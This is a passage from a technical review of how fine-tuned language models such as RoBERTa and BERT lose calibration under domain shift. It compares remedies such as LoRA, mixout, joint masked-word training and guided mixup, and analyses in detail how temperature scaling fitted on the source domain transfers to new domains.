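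$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}|$$

The inequality is true of any two numbers, so the argument depends on two claims that Carrell and colleagues base on experiments. The first is that networks trained with log loss usually have a training ECE near zero. The second is that the calibration gap, the last term above, is no larger than the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Together they imply that a model that does about as well on new data as on its training data will be well calibrated on the new data.

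In one experiment, Carrell and colleagues trained a network from scratch to tell pictures of cars from pictures of trucks, making 100 passes over the same 10,000 pictures. Early on, training and test ECE were both under 5 points, although test error was above 20%. Test error then fell, but training error fell faster, and test ECE rose. By the end, the network made almost no training errors, and its test ECE was close to its test error. When the network instead saw new pictures on every pass, test ECE went to zero and stayed there.

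In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three text datasets, using either the whole training set or a tenth of it, and tested it in-domain.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 10% of data | Accuracy, all data | ECE, 10% of data | ECE, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 94.0 | 97.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.2 | 94.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
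| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 76.6 | 86.0 | 11.4 | 9.5 |

A tenth of the data is only 500 to 900 texts, and RoBERTa trained on them for ten epochs, so it presumably classified nearly all of them correctly. ECE was higher with less data on all three datasets, as expected from the generalisation gap. However, the results are a weak test of the bound. When training error is close to zero, the bound requires only that ECE not exceed test error, which is true of any classifier that is overconfident in every bin.

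Carrell and colleagues did not test shifted data. If their bound held after a shift, RoBERTa's ECE of 9.6 and accuracy of 86.7% on TwitterPPDB would imply that it classified at least 96% of its Quora training pairs correctly. That is plausible after three passes over those pairs, but their work does not guarantee that the bound extends to tweets.

### Confidence during fine-tuning

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked confidence during fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa and T5, which generates its answers as text, and varied the amount of data, the number of training steps, the number of trainable weights and model size. In the first, under-fitted phase, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the second, over-fitted phase, accuracy barely changes but confidence keeps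 rising, and ECE rises with it. Confidence in wrong predictions increased throughout. Xie and colleagues have since reported the same late rise in calibration error in larger models, and their remedy anchors the final model to an early checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues also tested the finished models on other datasets. The table gives T5's results after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and on Amazon food reviews.

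| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.5 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 8.4 |
| | HANS | 55.1 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 37.3 |
| | ANLI | 31.3 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 54.3 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 91.0 | 97.0 | 82.1 | 4.9 |
| | SST-5 (film reviews) | 69.7 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 13.5 |
| | SemEval (tweets) | 55.0 | 82.5 | 69.9 | 21.8 |

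On ANLI, T5 was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. People wrote ANLI's pairs with a model in the loop to make inference difficult, so, like HellaSWAG, it exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of domain. In the more typical sentiment results, confidence fell on the new text, but accuracy fell further. Chen and colleagues add that the pattern reverses when the source dataset is the harder one and the model is more accurate on the target.

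Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not learn to be calibrated during fine-tuning, and that their results partly contradict the view that pretraining improves calibration. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had supported that view by showing that pretraining cut image classifiers' calibration error on CIFAR-100 by a factor of 4.1. Chen and colleagues object that earlier work overlooked confidence in wrong predictions, which pretraining raised in their experiments.

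Higher confidence in wrong predictions does not by itself show that fine-tuning has damaged calibration, because it can also result from higher accuracy. Suppose one classifier gives every text a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, and a better one gives every text 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet confidence in wrong predictions is 60% for the first and 90% for the second. The rise in expected calibration error (ECE) during the over-fitted phase is much better evidence of a problem.

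### The argument that fine-tuning forgets calibration

He and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. The pretrained model is calibrated at filling in masked words, in many domains.
2. Fine-tuning destroys the features that make this possible, which leaves the classifier overconfident outside its training domain.
3. Methods that keep the pretrained features restore calibration on the classification task.

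To test the first premise, He and colleagues hid tokens in seven datasets and measured how well RoBERTa's confidence in its guesses matched its accuracy. They hid 15% of the tokens, as in pretraining, and also tried 30% and 50%.

| Text | ECE, 15% hidden | ECE, 30% hidden | ECE, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| SNLI | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 |
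| Quora | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 |
| SWAG | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 |

These figures are low for a model choosing from a whole vocabulary, and hiding half the tokens raises them by at most 3 points. The exception is tweets, where RoBERTa's ECE in predicting words is 7.52 before fine-tuning, not far below its 9.55 as a fine-tuned paraphrase classifier. Fine-tuning therefore had the least calibration to erase on tweets, the dataset where miscalibration is hardest to fix.

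Other work supports the premise that pretraining supplies calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that ECE on word prediction settles at a low level early in pretraining, while accuracy keeps improving. A small generalisation gap would explain this, since a model that sees mostly new text has little chance to memorise it. If so, pretrained models are well calibrated because they train on so much data, and fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset loses that calibration because the model can memorise the examples, as it could with any small dataset.

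For the second premise, He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora and tracked its mean confidence on held-out Quora pairs, on TwitterPPDB and on unrelated Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103. Confidence rose on all three during training, but it was always highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it approached 100% after three epochs. Temperature scaling can't correct this ranking, because with two labels it doesn't change which texts get higher confidence than others. In plots of RoBERTa's internal vectors, texts from different domains were separate before fine-tuning and much harder to distinguish afterward.

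The Wikipedia result is hard to interpret. If the classifier calls these passages "not duplicate", near-certainty is defensible, because they are not two questions with the same intent. The experiment also doesn't measure forgetting directly, which would require putting the word-prediction layer back on the fine-tuned network and measuring its ECE on masked words again.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning must destroy calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* argues that log loss promotes calibration in fine-tuning as much as in pretraining, if the training data represent the task. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise predicts that language models give calibrated answers after either kind of training, though reinforcement learning can break that calibration. RoBERTa's low in-domain ECE is consistent with this theory, which doesn't extend to a new domain.

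### Ways to keep the pretrained features

He and colleagues tested the third premise, the one that matters in practice, using several existing methods and one of their own.

LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Because $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, a rank-8 addition to a 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. Adapters also leave the pretrained weights fixed, but insert small new modules between the existing parts of each layer. Both methods train the classification layer as usual.

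Two other methods let the pretrained weights change but limit how far they move. Pretrained weight decay penalises the weights' distance from their pretrained values $w_0$ by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. Mixout replaces a random selection of weights with their pretrained values at every training step. He et al. used a replacement probability of 0.9.

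Their own method, joint training, keeps the model practising its old task. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. The model classifies a batch of labelled pairs, which gives the usual log loss.
2. The model fills in masked words in a second batch of text, which needs no labels.
3. The optimiser adds the two losses, with a multiplier $\alpha$ on the second, and adjusts the shared network to lower the total.

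The second batch can come from the task's own sentences or from WikiText-103, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. In the WikiText version, the target for each masked word is the original model's full probability distribution, so the new model learns to reproduce the original's uncertainty as well as its best guess. A small penalty limits the size of the vectors that represent the labelled texts. It acts somewhat like temperature scaling, though He and colleagues found it had little effect on ordinary fine-tuning.

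The table shows ECE for RoBERTa, averaged over five runs.

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
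| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, WikiText | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

The most impressive result is the fall in calibration error from 10.09 to 1.27 on TwitterPPDB. Accuracy there was 86.5%, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the improvement comes from lower confidence. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa's mean confidence seems to be higher on tweets than on Quora pairs. With joint training on WikiText, mean confidence was at least 89.6% on Quora and at most 87.8% on tweets, so it was lower on tweets, as it should be.

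### Do the remedies work because they prevent forgetting?

A model that is calibrated when it predicts words may still be miscalibrated when it predicts labels. RoBERTa learned its word probabilities from a large amount of text, but it learns what counts as a duplicate question only from Quora's labels. It does not learn from pretraining that paraphrases are about half as common in the Twitter data, or that the annotators there used a different criterion.

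Larger language models may answer a multiple-choice question by predicting the letter of the answer as the next word, so their confidence on the task can be more closely connected to pretraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, show that several such models become overconfident after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They use the pretrained model's confidence to choose a temperature for the post-trained one. That confidence transfers only in part, because it describes the pretrained model's own answer and tends to be too low for the post-trained model's answer when the two differ. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which the models agree. Their method lowered ECE for one version of Google's Gemma 3 from 23.7 to 8.6 without any labels. However,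 post-training often includes reinforcement learning, so these results don't show the effect of training on labelled examples alone.

The table in He and colleagues' paper also supports the third premise less than the TwitterPPDB figure suggests. LoRA and adapters both leave every pretrained weight unchanged, yet they barely improve calibration on tweets. On HellaSWAG, LoRA halves the ECE while adapters make it worse. On SWAG, LoRA raises in-domain ECE from 1.38 to 5.12. ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. If LoRA's was too low on SWAG, its improvement on HellaSWAG may come from lower confidence everywhere rather than a better response to unfamiliar text.

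Some of the gains come with lower accuracy. LoRA lost 4.0 points on SWAG, 2.7 on Quora and 2.4 on MNLI, and Mixout lost 2.5 on TwitterPPDB. This suggests a rival explanation, that the methods help by stopping the model from fitting the source data so closely. Chen and colleagues found that confidence rises with the number of trainable weights, so a method that trains few of them should be less confident whether or not it preserves anything useful from pretraining. Comparing LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning at the same training loss would help separate the two explanations.

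Chen and colleagues' experiments also rule out the version of the forgetting account in which the new classification layer is the sole cause of overconfidence. They fine-tuned their models in the masked-word format, wrapping each text in a template with a blank for the label. The models still produced answers the way they had in pretraining, but they became overconfident anyway. Fine-tuning could still have erased calibration in the rest of the network.

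He and colleagues' best evidence comes from joint training. As they increased $\alpha$, the model's internal vectors stayed closer to the pretrained ones and ECE fell, until the masked-word task began to outweigh classification. The extra text seems to matter most on tweets. With the original words as targets, switching from task text to WikiText cut ECE on TwitterPPDB from 6.49 to 2.86, and using the pretrained model's probabilities as targets cut it further to 1.27. On HellaSWAG, the same switch left ECE unchanged at 7.64.

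The comparison was unequal, though, because He et al. chose the settings for joint training with validation data from both the source and target domains, but chose the learning rates for LoRA and adapters by in-domain accuracy alone. They settled on an $\alpha$ of 4 for Quora and 0.3 for SNLI. A developer would need labelled tweets to know that 4 was the right choice, and could instead use those tweets to correct the probabilities directly. The figure of 1.27 shows what joint training can achieve when tuned for the target domain, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone restores calibration.

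### Regularising with synthetic examples

Two other methods reduce overconfidence by training on artificial examples, without trying to preserve the pretrained model. Kong, Jiang and colleagues describe one in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They were responding to a comparison on 15 newsgroup topics, in which BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%) but had more than twice the ECE (9.5 against 4.0).

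Their method relies on the idea of a data manifold, the small region of all possible input vectors that real texts occupy. For each training text, it creates two artificial inputs:

1. The on-manifold example starts at the text's own vectors and takes a tiny step that brings its features closer to those of another training text. Its label is 90% the first text's and 10% the second's.
2. The off-manifold example takes a step ten times as large, in the direction that most increases the loss. The model learns to give all labels equal probability there.

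Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with two kinds of added examples. On-manifold examples are meant to keep confidence moderate on ordinary texts, and off-manifold examples are meant to lower it on unusual ones. In-domain ECE fell on all six topic-classification datasets, with almost no change in accuracy. On the full set of 20 newsgroups, it fell from 11.61 to 4.43, compared with 8.17 for temperature scaling. When Kong and colleagues used only one kind of example, the on-manifold kind reduced ECE more.

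Off-manifold examples mainly helped BERT recognise texts that fit none of its labels. Kong and colleagues mixed film reviews with the newsgroup posts and flagged every text below a confidence threshold. Their detection score, which averages performance over thresholds up to 0.5, rose from 21.7 to 63.9 out of 100, or to 43.9 without the off-manifold examples. When the unfamiliar texts came from five held-out newsgroups instead of film reviews, the score rose only from 2.7 to 9.7. These tests don't measure calibration under domain shift, where the old labels still apply.

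Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, did test their method on the three pairs of source and target datasets. Mixup creates a new example by blending two training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup trains a model on blends of examples and their labels. A blend of 70% entailment and 30% neutral has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the model is penalized for being certain of either label. However, when the examples were paired at random, mixup worsened calibration on natural language inference, raising RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) on MNLI from 3.62 to 16.85.

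Park and Caragea choose which examples to blend by difficulty and similarity. They first train a model and record each example's margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit, averaged over training epochs. Examples with margins above the median count as easy and the rest as hard or ambiguous. They then blend each example separately with the most similar and the most dissimilar examples from the other half, judging similarity by how strongly the loss responds to each logit. In the total loss, the original example has a weight of 80% and each blend has a weight of 10%.

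| RoBERTa | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
| Random mixup | 16.85 | 11.03 | 7.02 |
| Guided mixup | 1.41 | 3.94 | 2.40 |

Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The results varied widely between runs, and on MNLI the standard deviation was 1.9, larger than the mean. He et al. also compared their methods with a variant that smooths the targets as well, but smoothing changed the three averages by at most slightly over half a point.

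It is less clear why guided mixup improves calibration. Park and Caragea say that dissimilar mixup partners imitate out-of-domain text, while similar ones help in-domain. But both partners come from the source dataset, and on TwitterPPDB, removing the similar partner from the smoothed variant raised ECE from 3.96 to 10.43, while removing the dissimilar one raised it only to 5.17. Guided mixup doesn't limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values, yet it had a lower ECE than LoRA, adapters, weight decay and Mixout on both TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. A classifier can therefore become better calibrated on new text without any special effort to preserve what pretraining supplied.

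## Temperature scaling fitted on the training domain

Temperature scaling rescales the logits of a trained classifier by a single number, whereas the methods in the previous section change how the classifier is trained. It takes almost no compute and works very well on the source domain, but how much it helps on a target domain varies greatly.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has three steps:

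1. Freeze the fine-tuned classifier, run it on held-out source-domain examples, and save the logits and the true labels.
2. Find the positive number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on those examples when it divides every logit before the softmax.
3. Divide the logits of all future texts by the same $T$.

The corrected probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

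A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The predicted label never changes, because dividing all the logits by the same positive $T$ preserves their order, and so does the softmax. Accuracy therefore stays the same in every domain.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. They also show that someone without the logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1.

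Step 2 is an easy optimisation problem. Write $\beta = 1/T$. The log loss of one example is $\log \sum_j e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_y$, where $y$ is the true label. Averaging over $n$ examples and taking the derivative gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

The first term in the brackets is the true label's average logit if the scaled probabilities are correct, and the second is its actual logit. The two are equal on average at the best temperature. In an overconfident classifier, the true labels have lower logits than the probabilities imply, so $\beta$ must fall and $T$ must rise. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $\beta$ and has a single minimum if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples.

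If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the loss keeps falling as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted classifier becomes completely certain of every prediction. This can easily happen when the set is small. A classifier with 97% accuracy has about a one in five chance of classifying all of 50 examples correctly. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard.

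Minimizing log loss during training helped make the network overconfident, but minimizing it in step 2 can correct this because that step adjusts only one number, on examples the network has not seen. Some studies instead choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE. They have to try many temperatures because ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses the edge of a bin.

### What one number can change

If a four-option classifier gives one answer a logit of 4 and the others 0, its confidence in that answer is 0.95. Desai and Durrett found that the best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. These temperatures would lower the confidence to 0.93 and 0.59, respectively. The table also includes a more certain prediction and a less certain one.

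| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 (%) | At T = 1.10 (%) | At T = 2.77 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 85.7 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 58.6 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

Temperature changes the level of confidence but mostly preserves the ranking of texts by confidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising $T$ increases the entropy of every prediction (how spread out its probabilities are) unless its logits are all equal. Changing $T$ never lowers confidence on one text while raising it on another. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and raising $T$ shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the ranking stays exactly the same.

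With three or more labels, the ranking of predictions by confidence can change a little. Logits of (3, 2, −3) give a confidence of 0.73 and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 0.79. At $T = 2$ the confidences are 0.60 and 0.58, so the order is reversed. The first text has one strong alternative label, while the second has two weak ones, whose probabilities grow faster as $T$ rises. The reordering comes from the softmax arithmetic and uses no new information about the texts. If a classifier gives similar logits and 95% confidence to an easy pair and to one it has misclassified, no temperature will separate them.

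Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. It replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted on held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear form that never changes a predicted label. They argue that this favors temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, and nonlinear corrections when adjusting the temperature alone isn't enough.

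### Source temperatures on target data

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on the development half of each source dataset and applied it to both the source and target test sets. They also searched for the best temperature on each target, which requires target labels. The table gives their results for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Source → target | Model | ECE, source | ECE, target | Best T, source | Best T, target |
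|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.03 → 3.61 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 → 0.84 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Quora → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.71 → 0.97 | 8.51 → 7.15 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 → 0.88 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 2.49 → 0.85 | 12.62 → 12.83 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 → 0.76 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

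In-domain, every ECE falls to about 1 point, roughly what a perfectly calibrated model would show from sampling noise alone on test sets of this size. Out of domain, the temperature fitted on the training domain more than halves RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI, helps a little on tweets and does almost nothing on HellaSWAG.

The temperatures in the last two columns explain most of this. RoBERTa needs nearly the same temperature on MNLI as on SNLI, but on tweets it needs twice the Quora temperature. If it labels a pair of tweets with 99% confidence, the Quora temperature lowers this to 96.5%, while the Twitter temperature would lower it to 84%. The source temperature corrects the confidence in the right direction, but by far too little.

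Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to the degree of distribution shift. RoBERTa's results don't fit this if shift is measured by lost accuracy, because the model lost much less accuracy on tweets than on MNLI but needed a far higher temperature on tweets. The best temperature for the target domain seems to depend instead on how overconfident the model became.

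The HellaSWAG temperatures may be unreliable. BERT was already well calibrated on the half of that dataset not used for testing, so 3.61 is very unlikely to be the best temperature for that half. A temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, was about right, and the SWAG temperature is close to that.

One in-domain result is also hard to explain. BERT's ECE on SWAG falls from 2.49 to 0.85, but its fitted temperature is 0.99. With four options, a temperature of 0.99 can't raise any confidence by more than about 0.42 percentage points. For ECE to fall by 1.64 points, many predictions would have to sit just below the edge of a bin and cross it in a way that lowers ECE. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. It lists one temperature per dataset but averages ECE over five runs, so perhaps some runs needed a higher temperature and others a lower one, or 0.99 may be a misprint. RoBERTa's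 result on SWAG, with a temperature of 1.10, doesn't have this problem.

### The premise behind transfer

A correction fitted on one domain carries over to another if the same logits imply the same chance of being right in both:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{source}}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid z) = \mathbb{P}_{\text{target}}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid z)$$

If this holds, and the scaled confidence is right for each set of logits on the source, it is also right on the target. This is true however much the mix of logits differs, for example if the target contains many more doubtful cases.

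The premise can fail even when the labelling rules stay the same, because many different texts produce the same logits, and a classifier may label some kinds much more accurately than others. In the earlier example of sports and financial stories, a temperature fitted on the mixture would leave the confidence at 0.8, which is still too high for a financial newspaper.

Users can sometimes correct for a changed mix by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target text. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, gives two conditions for this reweighting: a given text must have the same label probabilities in both domains, and the source must cover every kind of text in the target. The first condition is plausible for SNLI and MNLI, but the second is doubtful because the photo captions in SNLI include little that resembles the telephone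 conversations in MNLI.

Shifts in label frequency cause a different problem on the paraphrase data. In the earlier example, where paraphrases become rarer, a paraphrase probability of 0.80 should fall to 0.62, and a non-paraphrase probability of 0.80 should rise to 0.91. A classifier that still outputs 0.80 for both is overconfident about the first and underconfident about the second. Changing the temperature moves both in the same direction, so it makes one of them worse.

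Adding a constant to one logit would correct both, but would also change some predicted labels. A pair with a 55% probability of being a duplicate on Quora would drop to 33% and be labeled a non-duplicate. This is an improvement, since the old label is now more likely to be wrong than right. Temperature scaling doesn't change predicted labels, so it preserves accuracy but can't recover any that was lost in the shift.

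A temperature fitted on the source domain can even shift confidence in the wrong direction on the target domain. If a classifier is underconfident on the source, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. BERT's temperature of 0.99 on SWAG is a very mild example, and its ECE on HellaSWAG rose slightly. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which temperatures below 1 were fitted on one chest X-ray collection and applied to another. ECE improved marginally at best, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. Some rise is unavoidable with a temperature below 1, but it matters a good deal if a doctor reviews only low-confidence cases.

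### Larger reductions, larger remaining errors

Dan and Roth also fitted temperatures on the source data, choosing the one with the lowest ECE. In-domain ECE then fell below 2 points for all six of their models on SNLI, MNLI and Quora. It remained as high as 4.6 points on a set of film reviews, where they had only 910 examples for fitting and 911 for testing.

The table shows how the source temperature affected the models trained on SNLI and on Quora. The rows run from the lowest to the highest ECE on SNLI before scaling.

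| Model | Raw ECE, SNLI | ECE removed, MNLI | ECE left, MNLI | Raw ECE, Quora | ECE removed, TwitterPPDB | ECE left, TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.86 | 0.23 | 8.13 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 7.69 |
| Tiny | 2.61 | 1.30 | 18.34 | 3.06 | 1.19 | 7.70 |
| BERT-base | 2.70 | 3.19 | 4.06 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 7.09 |
| Small | 3.63 | 3.39 | 11.16 | 3.87 | 1.51 | 7.50 |
| Mini | 3.64 | 2.69 | 12.92 | 2.79 | 1.96 | 8.07 |
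| Medium | 4.46 | 6.05 | 9.38 | 3.08 | 1.22 | 7.62 |

Temperature scaling tended to help less on the target domain when the model had needed less correction on the source domain. ALBERT was almost perfectly calibrated on SNLI, so its temperature was presumably close to 1, and it kept nearly all of its 8 points of calibration error on MNLI. The medium BERT was the worst calibrated on SNLI, and its temperature removed the most error on MNLI. Because the temperature is fitted only to source data, it barely changes the confidence of a classifier that is well calibrated there, even if that classifier is badly overconfident on other domains.

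Model size still matters on MNLI after scaling. BERT-base has 4.06 points of calibration error left, and the tiny model has 18.34. On tweets, all six models have 7 to 8 points left, so the source temperature makes the choice of model even less important there.

Desai and Durrett present temperature scaling mainly as a remedy for in-domain miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues seem to disagree. They also fitted the temperature on source data, but they report that temperature scaling reduced ECE more out-of-domain than in-domain, and they recommend it over the three other post-hoc and averaging methods they tested.

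Xiao and colleagues plot the change in ECE after scaling, while Desai and Durrett emphasise the ECE that remains. These two measures can favour different domains for the same model. Scaling lowered the ECE of Dan and Roth's medium BERT by 3.05 points on SNLI and 6.05 on MNLI, so the reduction was about twice as large out-of-domain, but the remaining ECE was 1.41 on SNLI and 9.38 on MNLI. All five of Xiao and colleagues' encoders were worse calibrated out-of-domain before scaling, which left more error to remove.

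One would also expect larger ECE reductions out-of-domain because of how the softmax works. In the table of logits above, a temperature of 1.10 lowers a confidence of 99.9% by only 0.1 points but lowers 71.1% by almost 4. RoBERTa is considerably less confident on MNLI than on SNLI, so the same temperature has more effect on MNLI, where ECE falls by 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 on SNLI. On tweets its confidence stays near the maximum, and the reduction is only slightly larger than on Quora. HellaSWAG doesn't fit this pattern, because confidence is much lower there but ECE still falls by less than a point.

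The choice of datasets also matters, since Xiao and colleagues' classifiers remained accurate on two of their three target datasets. Their recommendation of temperature scaling is sound because scaling can't lower accuracy and usually reduces calibration error. But a user who has to set a threshold needs to know how much error is left.

### Newer models and other languages

Temperature scaling still works well in-domain on larger models. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), the method cut ECE from 20.0 to 6.4 points on a set of hard school science questions and from 8.4 to 2.7 on an easier set.

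In the most detailed recent test of a source temperature, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026, *XDecideBench*) fitted one temperature per dataset on English examples and applied it unchanged in twelve languages, including English. The datasets were MASSIVE, which contains user requests labelled with one of 60 intents, and XNLI, which contains translated inference pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE among the languages for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, neither of them fine-tuned for the task.

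| Model | Dataset | English T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MASSIVE | 0.65 | 13.2–19.9 | 2.9–8.8 |
| | XNLI | 1.24 | 13.4–34.7 | 11.6–29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MASSIVE | 0.68 | 12.4–25.4 | 2.7–8.7 |
| | XNLI | 0.22 | 5.9–32.9 | 3.5–28.3 |

The English temperature transfers well for intent classification (MASSIVE) and poorly for natural language inference (XNLI), possibly because the miscalibration has a different cause in each task. On MASSIVE, both temperatures are well below 1, so the raw probabilities were too low in English. Šuppa and Kopčan computed these probabilities from the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, which may spread probability too evenly over 60 options whatever the language of the request. A single temperature can correct an error that is the same in every language. On XNLI, the remaining error varies from 11.6 to 29.9 points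 for the larger model, too wide a range for a single temperature to correct.

Poor transfer across languages doesn't fully explain the failure on XNLI. The larger model's ECE after scaling is at least 11.6 in every language, including English, the language of the fitting data. Its logits are probably miscalibrated in a way that no single temperature can correct.

These models were not fine-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned classifiers. Šuppa and Kopčan also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer an application allows. Many of these are language models fine-tuned for the purpose. For three such models, the temperatures fitted on English were between 0.78 and 1.20. After scaling, each had a lower ECE in every language than the Qwen model it was built from, although the difference was statistically significant in only 29 of 36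 comparisons.

In their threshold experiment, they fitted a temperature for each typed decision model on half of the English examples and used the other half to set a confidence threshold that allowed a 5% error rate. On XNLI, these settings gave error rates of 2.3% to 5.1% on English test pairs and 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of its answers in English and 10.8% in Swahili. A company using these settings in other languages would miss more errors on XNLI and have many more answers to review on MASSIVE.

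Studies of other large models also found miscalibration under domain shift after temperature scaling. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that fine-tuned and temperature-scaled Qwen3 models had an ECE of 2 to 4 points in-domain and 8 to 17 under domain shift. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that scaling only partly corrected Mistral-7B's overconfidence on out-of-domain data, and accuracy was still below confidence in the most confident bins.

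Letting the temperature depend on the input can avoid the limits of a single value. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, added a small network that computes a temperature for each token from a language model's internal vectors. They trained it on general instructions and answers, then tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a single temperature lowered ECE from 29.8 to 27.0, while the adaptive version lowered it to 12.5.

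The flexible temperature accounts for only part of that gain. When Xie, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on ordinary log loss, ECE was 22.6. It fell to 12.5 only after they changed the loss so that the training target gave every token equal probability whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. The language model had been trained on human preferences, which can damage calibration, so these figures may not carry over to a fine-tuned classifier. They do show that a correction fitted on unrelated text can transfer better when it uses more than the logits.

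## Recalibrating with data from the new domain or from several domains

A temperature fitted on Quora questions removed less than a fifth of RoBERTa's calibration error on tweets. Reliably removing more requires labels from the target domain or an assumption about how its labels relate to those of the source domain.

### Why source labels and target text are not enough

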